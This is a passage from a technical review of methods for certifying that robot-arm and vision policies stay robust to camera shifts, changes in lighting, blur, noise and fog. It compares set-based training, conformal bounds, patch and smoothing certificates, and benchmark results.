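The imitation loss measures how far the policy's movements are from the demonstrated ones. The width is half the range of the most uncertain output, relative to the size of the planned movement. The weight λ starts at zero, grows while the average width is above the target and shrinks while it is below. A training run takes about 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

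They compared this with three other ways to train the same network. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves out the width term. Consistency training penalizes different outputs for the normal and shifted pictures. Adversarial training searches the box for the point that changes the movement most and penalizes that change.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the zonotope bounds allowed a command to change by 600 to 1,000 units, depending on the training run. Set-based training cut this to between 1.6 and 2.6. But the simulator clips every command to between −1 and 1, as *FreeSpeed* (2026) describes. No command can therefore change by more than 2, so even the improved bounds provide almost no information about the arm.

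The policy itself did become steadier, though. When Huang and colleagues searched the box for the most harmful point, they found changes of 0.62 to 0.76 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.10 to 0.19 after set-based training.

### The conformal radius

Because the bounds are so loose, Huang and colleagues base their reported guarantee on sampling instead. They run the whole policy, including the encoder, and use conformal prediction to turn the observed changes into a limit. This step doesn't require zonotopes, so it would work for any policy. Set-based training only makes the limit smaller.

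They took 200 starting arrangements of the task "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it". For each arrangement, they picked one random camera pose, drawing each angle and distance uniformly from its range, and ran the policy on normal and shifted pictures of 16 recorded states. Each arrangement's score is the largest change in any translation or rotation command across all 16 states and ten steps. They left out the gripper command because it acts almost like a switch.

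For n scores and a coverage of 1 − α, the radius is the score with rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈201 × 0.99⌉ = ⌈198.99⌉ = 199,

counting from the smallest. With 200 rollouts it is therefore the second-largest score. If a new start and pose come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places among the others. In 199 of those places it does not exceed the radius, which gives a probability of 199/201, or 99.0%.

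The table shows the 99% radius for three training runs of each method.

| Training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.231 | 0.181 | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| Consistency | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.201 |
| Adversarial | 0.173 (failed behaviour test) | 0.138 | 0.114 | 0.138 |
| Set-based | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.077 | 0.111 |

A policy that ignored its camera would have a radius of zero, just as a constant classifier is certified everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore also require the arm to complete the task in at least 85% of 50 runs with the normal camera and at least 85% of 50 runs with a shifted one. The first adversarially trained policy failed this test, but all three set-based policies passed, and they succeeded in 86% to 98% of runs in a repeat with fresh starts.

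A command of one unit sets a target 5 cm or 0.5 radians away, so 0.111 corresponds to 5.5 mm or 3.2 degrees per step, compared with 9.6 mm or 5.5 degrees for ordinary fine-tuning. The arm itself moves less than this, presumably because it receives the next command before reaching its target. *RESETTLE* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, gives a calibrated scale of only 1.0 to 1.2 cm per unit.

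*Is Success All You Need?* (2026) reports that changed inputs can substantially alter an arm's path even when the arm still completes its task. Such changes may not show up in success rates, but they may bring the arm close to a person or an obstacle.

Training on real camera shifts in the simulator is a simpler remedy that provides part of the benefit. In a separate comparison, policies trained this way had a mean radius of 0.171, compared with 0.301 for policies trained on randomly rotated and shifted images. Adding the set-based loss lowered the radius further, to 0.101.

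### Uneven results on the other tasks

Huang and colleagues then trained one policy per method on each of the ten tasks. The baseline method here trains on randomly rotated and shifted images. Success rates are listed for the normal camera first, then the shifted one.

| Task | Success, baseline | Success, set-based | Radius, baseline | Radius, set-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and sauce in basket | 60%, 58% | 30%, 34% | 0.132 | 0.048 |
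| Cheese and butter in basket | 42%, 52% | 44%, 42% | 0.137 | 0.083 |
| Moka pot on stove | 84%, 90% | 92%, 96% | 0.147 | 0.089 |
| Bowl in drawer | 98%, 100% | 94%, 92% | 0.250 | 0.293 |
| Two mugs on plates | 68%, 74% | 42%, 50% | 0.180 | 0.075 |
| Book in caddy | 96%, 84% | 96%, 92% | 0.163 | 0.050 |
| Mug and pudding | 42%, 38% | 68%, 62% | 0.134 | 0.119 |
| Soup and cheese in basket | 78%, 66% | 48%, 62% | 0.430 | 0.084 |
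| Two moka pots on stove | 28%, 32% | 14%, 12% | 0.086 | 0.084 |
| Mug in microwave | 78%, 74% | 60%, 62% | 0.161 | 0.053 |

The median reduction in the radius is about twofold, but much of it comes from policies that perform poorly. On four of the five tasks where the radius at least halved, the arm also succeeded less often. On the fifth, the book task, the radius fell by two thirds while the success rate stayed about the same or improved.

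Set-based training passes the 85% test on three tasks, while the baseline passes it on only one. That difference is fragile, because the baseline missed the threshold by one run out of 50 on both the moka pot and book tasks. On the bowl task, which the main experiment used, set-based training gave a slightly larger radius than the baseline. This result comes from one training run and five initial states, so it does not overturn the main result, but it shows how much the radius can vary with the setup.

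### Coverage on average, at recorded states

The guarantee applies to a random start paired with a random pose, so it does not limit the damage from the worst pose in the range. A sample of 200 random poses also barely covers the extremes, since the chance that all six offsets are within 10% of their limits is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A real camera stays in the pose it has slipped into, so if that pose is bad, the radius could fail on far more than 1% of starts.

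The 99% guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, explain that the coverage achieved with one sample follows a beta distribution, which for 200 rollouts at 99% is Beta(199, 2). The true coverage therefore has about a 40% chance of being below 99% and about a 9% chance of being below 98%. Huang and colleagues observed coverage of 99% to 100% on 100 further starts, but that is too few to distinguish 98% from 99%. To be 95% confident of at least 99% coverage, they would need to use 299 calibration rollouts and take the largest score as the radius.

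All of this assumes that real drift follows the chosen distribution. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes corrections for when it does not, but they require a limit on how far the two distributions differ. In one of its examples, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by an estimated 0.129 at most. Without a correction, a mismatch of that size could lower 99% coverage to about 86%. The size of the range matters too. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) tests a policy under camera calibration errors with standard deviations of up to 50 mm and 5 degrees, well beyond 1 mm and 1 degree.

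The 16 states for each start come from recordings of two reference policies using an unshifted camera. An arm that acts on shifted pictures would soon leave the recorded paths, and its errors could build up from step to step, as in the braking and taxiing examples. The radius therefore limits how much a camera shift changes the commands at the recorded states, but it does not limit where the arm ends up or show that it avoids a collision. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) make the same distinction between sampled guarantees, which cover a share of outcomes, and reachability analysis with a model, which covers every trajectory.

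Huang and colleagues note that a deterministic link from camera poses to the 32 numbers would bring the method closer to an end-to-end guarantee. The bounds behind the interface would also have to be much tighter, since they currently allow almost any command.

### Larger policies: masks and votes

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn images and a written instruction into movements. These models can have billions of parameters, so the available certificates treat them as black boxes.

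*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies whole runs of such models against an attacker who places a printed patch in view. The method covers part of the picture with a mask, runs the policy, and then repeats this with a second mask in every position of a grid. One of these positions must hide the patch completely. If the movement stays nearly the same for all of them, then the movement is close to what the policy would have chosen without the patch. The method certifies a run if every decision in it passes, so the guarantee covers the path the arm actually takes.

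On LIBERO tasks under patch attacks, between 62% and 94% of runs succeeded with a certificate, depending on the model. On a real arm, six of ten trials succeeded, and three of those six had a certificate. The certificate limits how far the arm's movements can deviate, and it guarantees success only if all movements within that limit are assumed to complete the task. It does not cover a shifted camera, because the shift changes the whole image and no mask can hide that change.

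Randomized smoothing can also certify large models. Seferis, Wu and colleagues point out in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) that if a robot chooses from a fixed list of commands, such as "gripper-open" or "base-forward", each command can serve as a class. A vote over copies of the image with Gaussian pixel noise then gives the usual certified radius, whatever the size of the model. Arms that receive continuous movement commands, like the one in LIBERO, would need a different kind of vote.

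The robot case is only theoretical so far. Seferis and colleagues tested the method on the vision-language models LLaVA 1.6 and Llama 3.2, to certify that a manipulated picture cannot make them answer harmful requests. With LLaVA, using 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors and gave about 60% of the radius that 1,000 copies gave in 38 seconds.

These certificates cover pixel changes with a small l2 norm, and the radii are similar to those for image classifiers. Most camera shifts change the image by more than this, as do all but the faintest changes in brightness. Hu and colleagues' pixel-wise method could in principle extend the certificates to camera motion by certifying many closely spaced poses. But that method needed 3,500 pictures for 10 mm of movement along one axis, and certifying them at 38 seconds each would take about 37 hours.

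## What lighting and weather changes do to the image a model receives

Certificates for brightness, contrast and blur cover changes to a finished image. Lamps, clouds and fog change the light that enters the camera, and the camera then sets the exposure, corrects the colours and compresses the image. A certified brightness range therefore means little until someone works out which changes in lighting or weather it corresponds to.

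### From the scene to the pixels

The light that reaches the camera from a surface depends on how much light falls on the surface and what share of it the surface reflects. If every lamp in a room dims by half, the light from every surface halves. If one lamp goes out or the sun moves, the light from each surface changes by a different factor and the shadows move, so no single number describes the change.

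The lens then blurs the light. A single blur kernel describes this if everything is at the same distance from the lens, but defocus varies with distance, so a real scene needs several kernels. A bright lamp can also cause flare, which adds light in parts of the image far from the lamp.

Exposure multiplies the light by the same factor across the image, which depends on the shutter time, the aperture and the electronic gain. A uniform change in lighting does the same, so automatic exposure can cancel it. But keeping the shutter open ten times as long makes the streak from a moving object ten times as long, and raising the gain instead amplifies noise. Since the whole picture usually gets one exposure, a bright window coming into view also makes the camera darken everything else.

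Sensor noise comes partly from the randomness of light. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%. With 11.5 times less light, it collects 870 and varies by about 29, or 3.4%. The noise differs from pixel to pixel, so no brightness or blur parameter describes it, and the older certificates for pixel changes fit it better. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) verified an aviation network against noise, brightness and contrast, and found the network considerably more vulnerable to noise than to the other two.

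White balance multiplies red, green and blue by separate factors, so it has three parameters where contrast has one. The image is still linear in these parameters, so an extra layer with three inputs would represent the change exactly, apart from clipping.

Next, the tone curve converts the amount of light into a pixel value. A common approximation raises the light, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power 1/2.2. Multiplying the light by s then multiplies the pixel value by s^(1/2.2), whatever its starting value, so the contrast parameter captures uniform dimming exactly under this curve. TSS certified ImageNet classifiers for contrast reductions of up to 40%, which corresponds to about a threefold drop in light. A brightness offset fits much worse, because adding 0.1 to a pixel of 0.1 corresponds to 4.6 times as much light, while adding it to a pixel of 0.8 corresponds to 1.3 times as much.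 Many cameras use an S-shaped curve, for which even the contrast parameter is only approximate.

The tone curve also affects blur, because the lens and the shutter blur the light before the camera applies the curve. Halfway across a blurred edge between black and white, the sensor receives half the light, and the curve converts this to a pixel value of 0.73. Blurring the finished image gives 0.5 instead, and this is the kind of blur that the certificates from Brückner and Lomuscio and from TSS cover. A verifier could undo the curve, blur the image and reapply the curve, but the pixel values would no longer change linearly with blur strength.

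JPEG compression splits the picture into small blocks and rounds the strength of the patterns in each one. Rounding makes pixel values jump, so DeepG's slope limits don't apply. But the usual quality setting is a whole number from 1 to 100, so you can check every setting for one uncompressed picture by running the network on all 100 compressed versions. This doesn't work if brightness also varies continuously.

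### A room 11.5 times darker

In a November 2026 experiment with a robot arm, Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, measured both the light in the room and the pictures the cameras produced. Four policies were trained on the same 50 demonstrations. The arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Each policy made ten attempts at about 520 lux, close to the level in the demonstrations, and ten at about 45 lux.

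The policies succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. The light at the two camera positions fell more than tenfold, but mean image brightness fell by 3% on the fixed camera and 19% on the wrist camera. With a tone curve of 1/2.2, those drops correspond to about 7% and 38% less recorded light.

Both cameras were set to automatic exposure and white balance, which probably compensated for most of the drop. Cowling did not repeat the test with exposure locked, and read the settings only after the low-light runs. If the exposure had been fixed and the dimming uniform, the same tone curve would have cut every pixel value by 67%. That is far outside the 40% contrast range of TSS, whereas a uniform 19% drop is well inside it. Whether the same change in room lighting falls within a certified range can therefore depend on a camera setting.

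The sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change in success runs from a drop of 23 percentage points to a rise of 19, and Cowling puts the probability of an average drop of 10 points or more at 19%. An operator ran one low-light block twice by mistake. The policy succeeded 7 times out of 10 in both runs, but the two runs had the same result for only 6 of the 10 ball positions, about as many as expected by chance.

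Cowling lowered the light by switching off the lamps and screening the windows, which also changed its colour and direction, and ran the low-light attempts a day later. On the fixed camera, the normal-light pictures were 47% more saturated than the training pictures at about the same light level, so matching the lux reading alone would not have revealed the difference in colour. The low-light pictures matched the training colours more closely.

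Automatic exposure also complicates the closed-loop proofs because it takes time to adjust. When a car leaves a tunnel, the first pictures may be far too bright. The picture then depends on the light a moment ago as well as the light now. Modeling this in the braking benchmark would require adding the current exposure to the system's state.

### When changes in light do cause failures

Other robots have done much worse when the light changed. In *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot on three tasks, with 12 trials of each. With their own image encoder, average success, including partial credit, fell from 81% in the original light to 43% when they dimmed the lights and 51% when they added a bulb that cast shadows over the workspace. With MVP, an older encoder, it fell from 52% to 17% in dimmed light and 6%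 with the added bulb. Automatic exposure can offset dimming but cannot remove a shadow, because it applies one factor to the whole picture.

Simulation allows many more trials. *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024) varied lighting, camera pose, objects and backgrounds, and found that results from its simulated and real tests agreed closely. *LIBERO-Plus*, by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), applies seven kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks. According to *DIVA* (2026), it has 10,030 variants, of which 1,599 change the camera and 1,142 change the light. The table shows success rates for five of the ten models that Fei's team tested.

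| Model | Unchanged | Camera changed | Light changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% |

Across all ten models, success fell by an average of 62 percentage points for camera changes and 30 for light changes. The gap depends partly on the chosen ranges. The camera could move to twice its original distance, swing 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or turn by 2 to 10 degrees. Huang and colleagues studied shifts of only 1 degree and 1 mm.

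Wrist cameras help because the benchmark moves only the fixed camera, and because lighting changes affect their close-up view less. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's picture with a black image, three models that had a wrist camera still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time.

Newer policies have improved more on changes in light than on changes in camera position. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeds on 98.3% of the light variants but only 69.7% of the camera variants. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds on 86.8% and 60.9%, respectively, although a rival reached about 76% on the camera variants.

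These tests vary the light's colour and direction, the highlights on shiny surfaces and whether objects cast shadows. Few of these changes are a uniform shift in brightness or contrast, so the usual certificates would not cover most of them. The simulator also changes the picture directly, whereas real cameras partly correct such changes. Cowling suggests that this difference may explain some of the disagreement between studies about how harmful lighting is.

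### Blur, darkness and noise on a working arm

*Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test suite that switches among rain, snow, haze, motion blur, noise, low light and JPEG compression during a task. These corruptions cut the average score of DreamerV3, a widely used learning agent, from 769 to 562 over eight simulated control tasks. The drop varied widely by task. The score fell from 749 to 13 on a task that involves making a cheetah run, but only from 974 to 915 on a walking task.

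They also tested a real robot arm, using a policy based on π0.5, a later model in the π0 series. The arm had to place a cube in a box and a cup on a coaster.

| Condition | Cube | Cup |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Artificial motion blur | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Dim room with added noise | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Artificial low light | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The test in the last row is close to the locked-exposure test that Cowling's experiment lacks, though it used a different robot and different tasks. Software cut pixel values by 72%, equivalent to a 16-fold drop in light under the tone curve above, and added some noise. The policy still succeeded in 18 of 20 trials.

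In the dim room, the fixed camera's pictures had a mean value of 15 to 19 on the scale from 0 to 255, compared with about 128 in normal light. Fang and colleagues then added noise with a standard deviation of 12.5, nearly as large as the mean itself. In the artificial low light, the noise was about 13.5, but the pictures were about twice as bright. The researchers did not run the arm in the dim room without the added noise, so the failures could come from the darkness, the noise or both.

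The motion blur was also severe. By their formula, it smeared each picture over about 45 pixels, a fifth of its width, in a new random direction for every frame. The arm reached the objects but failed to grasp them. Existing certificates for linear blur cover small image classifiers rather than robot policies.

On recorded frames from the real arm, even the strongest rain, snow and haze changed the policy's joint error by at most 8%, while the strongest blur raised it by 134%.

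A network that repairs each image before the policy sees it raised success under blur to 19 of 20 for the cube and 16 of 20 for the cup. In the dim room, the policy with this network succeeded 18 and 15 times out of 20, respectively. The repair network is a practical defence but gives no guarantee, and a verifier would have to include it in the proof.

### Fog as a worked example

Fog dims the light from an object and adds scattered light of its own, called airlight. The standard model for a pixel is

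pixel = A + (J − A) × exp(−b × d),

where J is the object's colour in clear air, A is the airlight, d is the distance to the object and b is the density of the fog.

If a dark car with J = 0.2 is 50 metres away, the airlight is 0.8 and the fog density is 0.02 per metre, then b × d is 1 and the car's pixel becomes 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.58. Applying the same fog again gives 0.8 − 0.22 × 0.37 = 0.72. The formula gives the same value for a single fog of density 0.04.

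The same holds for any two densities. After the first fog, the pixel differs from A by (J − A) × exp(−b₁d). The second fog multiplies this difference by exp(−b₂d), so the result is

A + (J − A) × exp(−(b₁ + b₂) × d).

If the airlight is constant, the fog is uniform and the distances are known, applying fog twice is equivalent to applying it once with the two densities added, so fog is resolvable. Density can't be negative, so the method TSS uses for Gaussian blur would apply directly. If random densities come from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.02 per metre and the leading class gets 90% of the vote, the certificate would cover added fog of up to 1.61 × 0.02 = 0.032 per metre. At that density, visibility, commonly defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, is about 93 metres.

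A deterministic verifier could also handle this model, because each pixel moves towards the airlight along a curve that bends in only one direction as the fog density grows. The straight line between the curve's endpoints bounds it on one side, and a tangent bounds it on the other. If everything in the scene is at the same distance, the picture fades into the fog colour, which is the haze model that *DeepCert* verifies.

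To run the vote, a deployed system has to add more fog to the picture it receives, which requires a distance for every pixel. Often it doesn't have these distances and has to estimate them. If all its estimates are wrong by the same factor, the error only rescales the density. But if it places a car too near and a wall too far away, the added fog no longer matches the real fog, and the densities no longer add. Estimating distance from the foggy picture itself is risky because the estimates may change as the fog thickens.

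Real fog is also patchy, so its density along the line of sight differs from pixel to pixel, and one number cannot describe it. At night, a car's headlights light up the fog ahead, so the airlight varies across the image and changes with the density.

The formula describes light, so the system must undo the camera's tone curve before it adds fog. Fog that brightens the scene can also make automatic exposure darken the picture. The airlight in the recorded image is then lower than A, so a vote that still adds fog of colour A covers the wrong set of images.

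Even the test suites simplify fog. In the suite by Fang and colleagues, how thick the haze is at a pixel depends only on the pixel's row, and it is thickest at the bottom of the image. In a road scene, the bottom usually shows the nearest ground, where real fog has the least effect.

### Certificates for rain, snow, shadow and glare

Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, certify networks against "rainy" and "foggy" filters, among other changes. Their method, GCert, takes a picture's latent code z for a generative network G and finds a direction s in the space of codes that makes the picture look foggier. The certificate covers all images

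G(z + δ × s), for δ from 0 to a chosen maximum.

These codes lie on a straight line, so the verifier can calculate exactly how the output changes along it. As δ grows, the input to each ReLU unit in the first layer changes linearly. If one input is −0.1 + 0.4δ, the unit outputs zero until δ reaches 0.25, and then its output rises linearly. Each layer only adds more bends at points the verifier can compute, so it can follow the whole path through the generator and the classifier without loose bounds. It can also compute the share of the path on which the prediction stays the same. This method requires a piecewise linear generator, such as one built from ReLU units.

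Moving an ordinary generator's input in one direction may change several things in the image at once, such as an animal's posture and the way it faces. Yuan and colleagues therefore choose directions at right angles to one another and retrain the generator so that its images change gradually.

The proof is exact for the generator's images, but nothing guarantees that real fog looks like them. The generator's version of fog comes from its training pictures, and δ does not correspond to a density or a visibility in metres. Yuan and colleagues state that GCert cannot certify changes that were absent from the generator's training data. Wong and Kolter's useful certificates on CIFAR-10 also did not cover fog, frost or snow.

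Describing falling rain or snow takes far more parameters than a single strength. At its standard setting, Fang and colleagues' simulated rain has 300 streaks, each with two position coordinates, a length and an angle, and all 1,200 of these numbers change in every frame. If the streaks are held in place, the image is linear in their opacity, which makes verification easy, but the proof covers only that one pattern. Sampling many patterns, as in CC-Cert, gives only an average-case guarantee.

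Shadows raise a similar problem. Darkening a shadow whose outline is fixed is a fade between two images, which one extra layer can represent. When the sun or an object moves, the outline moves too, and pixels along it can change suddenly from light to dark. None of the methods described here certifies a network against a moving shadow or glare from a low sun. Glare is especially difficult because, like a bright lamp, it can saturate the sensor.
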